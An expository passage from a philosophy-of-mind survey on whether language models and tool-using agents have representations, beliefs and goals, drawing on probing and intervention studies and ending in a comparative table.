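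In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result for models trained on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the paths accurately, but unlike Newton's laws, the force laws implicit in their predictions did not carry over well to new physics problems. In both cases, many local regularities were enough for accurate predictions. By Gładziejewski's standard, these results are poor evidence of structural representation, since the models succeeded on familiar cases even though what they had learned did not match the city or the physics as a whole.

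Whether a model forms a coherent representation seems to depend heavily on its training data. In the 2024 study, a model trained on random games of Othello passed tests of coherence that a model trained on championship games failed. As van Duijn and colleagues suggest, random play probably reaches more of the possible positions, while experts keep to a small part of them. A network may form a consistent representation only when it has no easier way to succeed in training.

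A third experiment comes closer to testing whether models represent goals. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, writes rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, internal states representing possible rhyme words became active. When the researchers suppressed the state for the planned word or inserted one for another word, the model wrote a different second line.

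The state for the rhyme word plausibly represents a goal by Ward's criterion, because many different lines could lead to the same word. The result also shows that a model trained to predict the next word can look further ahead. But this goal lasts for one line of verse, and the experiment does not show whether the model has longer-lasting goals.

### Five conditions and a split verdict

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

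1. Internal states carry information about the world. Probes of Llama-2, a model trained only on text, recovered the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events.
2. These states affect what the system does. After "I ate these", a model should favour "apples" over "apple". If editing the state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" likelier, the model was using that state. Experiments of this kind have worked for grammatical number and for some facts.
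3. The states lead to one another in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. When GPT-4 judged whether an improvised object was a mop, it gave more weight to the object's structure than to why someone had made it, as people do.
4. Relations among the states mirror relations in the world. In many models, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is similar to the step from "woman" to "queen".
5. A process of selection, namely training, produced the states.

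The evidence for the third condition is the weakest. The researchers in the mop experiment examined only GPT-4's answers and did not conclude that it had built a causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, but they think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

Goldstein and Levinstein are far less confident in their verdict on action. Beliefs and desires have to work together to produce behaviour, and a system could represent a great deal but behave too erratically to have either. Small changes in a prompt's wording can make a language model behave very differently, which they consider perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires.

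Language models seem to want different things in different conversations, and there are two possible explanations. Each conversation might produce a separate short-lived agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second explanation is hard to test by behaviour alone, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please the user. The evidence for it would be much stronger if researchers found an internal state that tracked the user's approval, and changed the model's answers on many subjects by altering it.

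Coding agents give stronger evidence of action than chatbots do. An agent of this kind combines a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. It can divide a large task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user describe this behaviour naturally. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for doubt:

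- Users set the agent's goals.
- The agent begins each session without memories of earlier ones.
- Training, developers' instructions and users' requests all shape its behaviour, with no clear ranking among them. Raphaël Millière argues that the training meant to give models good values produces only shallow habits that depend on the prompt.

The first two reasons are not very strong. A courier's goals also come from other people, and a person with severe amnesia can still make lunch. The third is more serious because it bears directly on Shea's coherence requirement. An agent that follows its user's request in one step and a conflicting instruction from its developers in the next may finish neither task.

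Goldstein and Levinstein expect realists to find the question easier to settle than instrumentalists will, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. This access doesn't guarantee understanding, but it lets researchers base claims about a model's beliefs and goals on evidence other than what the model says.

### Standards for belief

A state can represent a disc or a city without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for a belief-like state, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a language model because it can't use the winnings. They therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false.

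Accuracy requires that the state mostly mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects where the model should know the answers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do well by this standard, but their test sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", never included the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even after training on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something other than truth that merely correlates with it in simple sentences.

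Coherence requires that these marks fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its mark. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer should not think it is both. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because marks that tracked what most Westerners believe, or what is true in a fictional world, could also be coherent.

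Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way on every subject. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this: the pattern that separated true from false differed even between positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is a practical requirement, because without it researchers would not know where to look. It is a poor requirement for agency, because a system that kept track of cities in one way and numbers in another could still act successfully on both.

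The last standard, use, matters most for action. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella, not a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as a belief. Such tests are harder than changing "apples" to "apple", because how a belief affects the model's advice depends on the model's goal. The same true belief helps an honest adviser and a liar equally, but leads them to say opposite things, so researchers need some idea of a model's goals before they can fully test its beliefs.

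Zhu and colleagues ran a related experiment in 2024 on two small models, using false-belief stories like the one about the toy moved from a box to a basket. Using probes, they could separately identify from the models' internal states where a character thought an object was and where it really was. Altering these states changed the models' answers, including on tasks they had not used to train the probes. This is evidence that the models track other people's beliefs, which Longin's middle criterion for agency requires. But Bortoletto and colleagues found that the internal states for a character's belief also shift with changes in wording that should not matter.

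### Disagreements about format

Most of these experiments concern what models represent, but philosophers also disagree about the format of those representations. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) accepts that language models represent the world but argues that they use a simpler format than people do. He distinguishes three families of format: sets, which have no order, so {milk, eggs} is the same set as {eggs, milk}; lists, which have an order; and "supralinear" formats, which have more structure than a list, as a family tree does.

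Klein thinks human language needs the richest family of formats. In "the dog that chased the cats barks", "barks" belongs with "dog", although "cats" is next to it, and a tree can show this directly. He uses the mathematics of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to argue that it supports at most list-like formats. A model may still carry information *about* trees, just as a list of parents and children carries information about a family tree.

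Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single format or kind of vehicle. A model first turns each piece of text into a code number that is only a label, so neighbouring numbers may stand for unrelated words. Later in the process, directions among the activations and distances between them both carry content. Mallory counts the distances as structural representations only if the network calculates with them, as the attention heads in a transformer do. This standard is useful for the colour and city experiments. A map drawn from a model's activations shows a match, but the match guides the model's behaviour only if some later step depends on it.

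If Klein is right, language models are poor guides to how people think, but this would not rule out agency, because neither Ward's nor Shea's criteria require a goal to have a tree structure. Klein's detailed examples also come from the first generation of GPT models, although he intends the argument to apply to their general design.

### Whether models represent their own states

A higher-order representation is a state that represents another state of the same system, such as a person's awareness of her own uncertainty. Patrick Butlin argues in a 2026 paper, which Sprevak and Fallon summarise, that there is some initial but inconclusive evidence of such states in language models.

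Experiments on whether models can detect or predict their own states and behaviour have had mixed results. In 2025 Lindsey added a pattern associated with writing in capital letters to a model's activations, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Binder and colleagues found that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour better than a second model could after learning from records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

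In 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a part of a model's activity whose contents the model can report, which they call J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close similarities between J-space and the "global workspace", which in their theory of consciousness makes information available throughout the brain. They also stress differences, including the model's lack of a body and of a lasting memory for events. A collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

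None of this has to amount to introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova rejects the "lightweight" view that a system introspects whenever it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so success at a task that depends on them does not by itself show that a separate process monitors them. The lightweight ability may still be the one that is useful for agency. McCarthy's imagined heating system could detect when its attempt to close a valve had failed and try something else, without having a rich inner life.

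### Whether "representation" means the same thing in AI

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use. Yetman also notes that engineers call almost anything between a network's input and its output a representation.

This is a good reason to ignore arguments that draw conclusions about minds directly from engineers' vocabulary. It does not affect the Othello experiment in the same way, because the experiment's evidence does not depend on what anyone calls the model's internal board state. That state carries information about the board and guides the model's moves, and when researchers alter it to misrepresent the board, the model makes the wrong moves. Most states that engineers call representations have not passed such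 a test.

### The model, the persona and the whole system

The question "Is it an agent?" can be about the model, the persona or the system. The model is the trained network, which turns text into probabilities for the next word. The persona is the character the model produces, such as a patient tutor or a pirate. The system combines the model with what van Duijn and colleagues call a "harness", a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and stores its notes.

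Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that conversing with a chatbot amounts to engaging in a fiction in which the user's imagination plays a central role. This fits a chatbot playing a pirate, since the pirate's longing for treasure is no evidence that the model wants treasure. But a fiction can have real effects. If a system plays a thrifty shopper with real money and consistently refuses expensive offers, the persona's thrift explains what it buys, so the persona's goals need to appear somewhere in the states that control the system.

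Those states may lie outside the model. Suppose a coding agent keeps a file that says "make all the tests pass" and reads it before every step. Changing that line changes what the agent does for hours, and the agent can pursue the goal by many different means. The line seems to meet Ward's criterion as a part of the system, even if the model has no lasting goal of its own. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's memory, and the file could play a similar role. Searle would answer that the file's words have only the meaning that English speakers give them. The model's activations have a better claim to meaning of their own, because training may have given them functions.

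Researchers have studied the insides of models far more than those of working agents. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no evidence from probes or interventions about agents' internal states. They know of no experiment that has altered an agent's representation of another player's beliefs during a cooperative game to see whether its moves change. Researchers therefore know about agents mainly from their behaviour.

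The table applies five criteria to three kinds of system. "Shown" means that experiments or the known design settle whether the system passes or fails. "Disputed" means that there is evidence but researchers disagree about what it establishes, and "untested" means that nobody has tested the criterion directly. The verdicts are extrapolations from the evidence above.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bare language model | Tool-using agent |
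|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable response to some condition | Shown: its strip bends with the temperature | Shown: Othello-GPT's states follow the board | Shown in behaviour: it revises code after a failed test |
| Function of carrying information | Disputed: its makers supply the function | Disputed: training may reward truth or only approval | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Structural resemblance that guides behaviour | Disputed: an ordered set of readings may be too little | Disputed: good evidence for Othello, poor for taxi routes | Untested inside the model during a task |
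| Flexible pursuit of a goal that it represents | Shown to fail: it can use only the heater | Disputed: it plans a rhyme, but only one line ahead | Untested for a goal state inside the model, though its methods vary |
| Coherence among goals | Shown, but only because it has a single goal | Disputed: its apparent goals change with the prompt | Disputed: training, instructions and requests may conflict |
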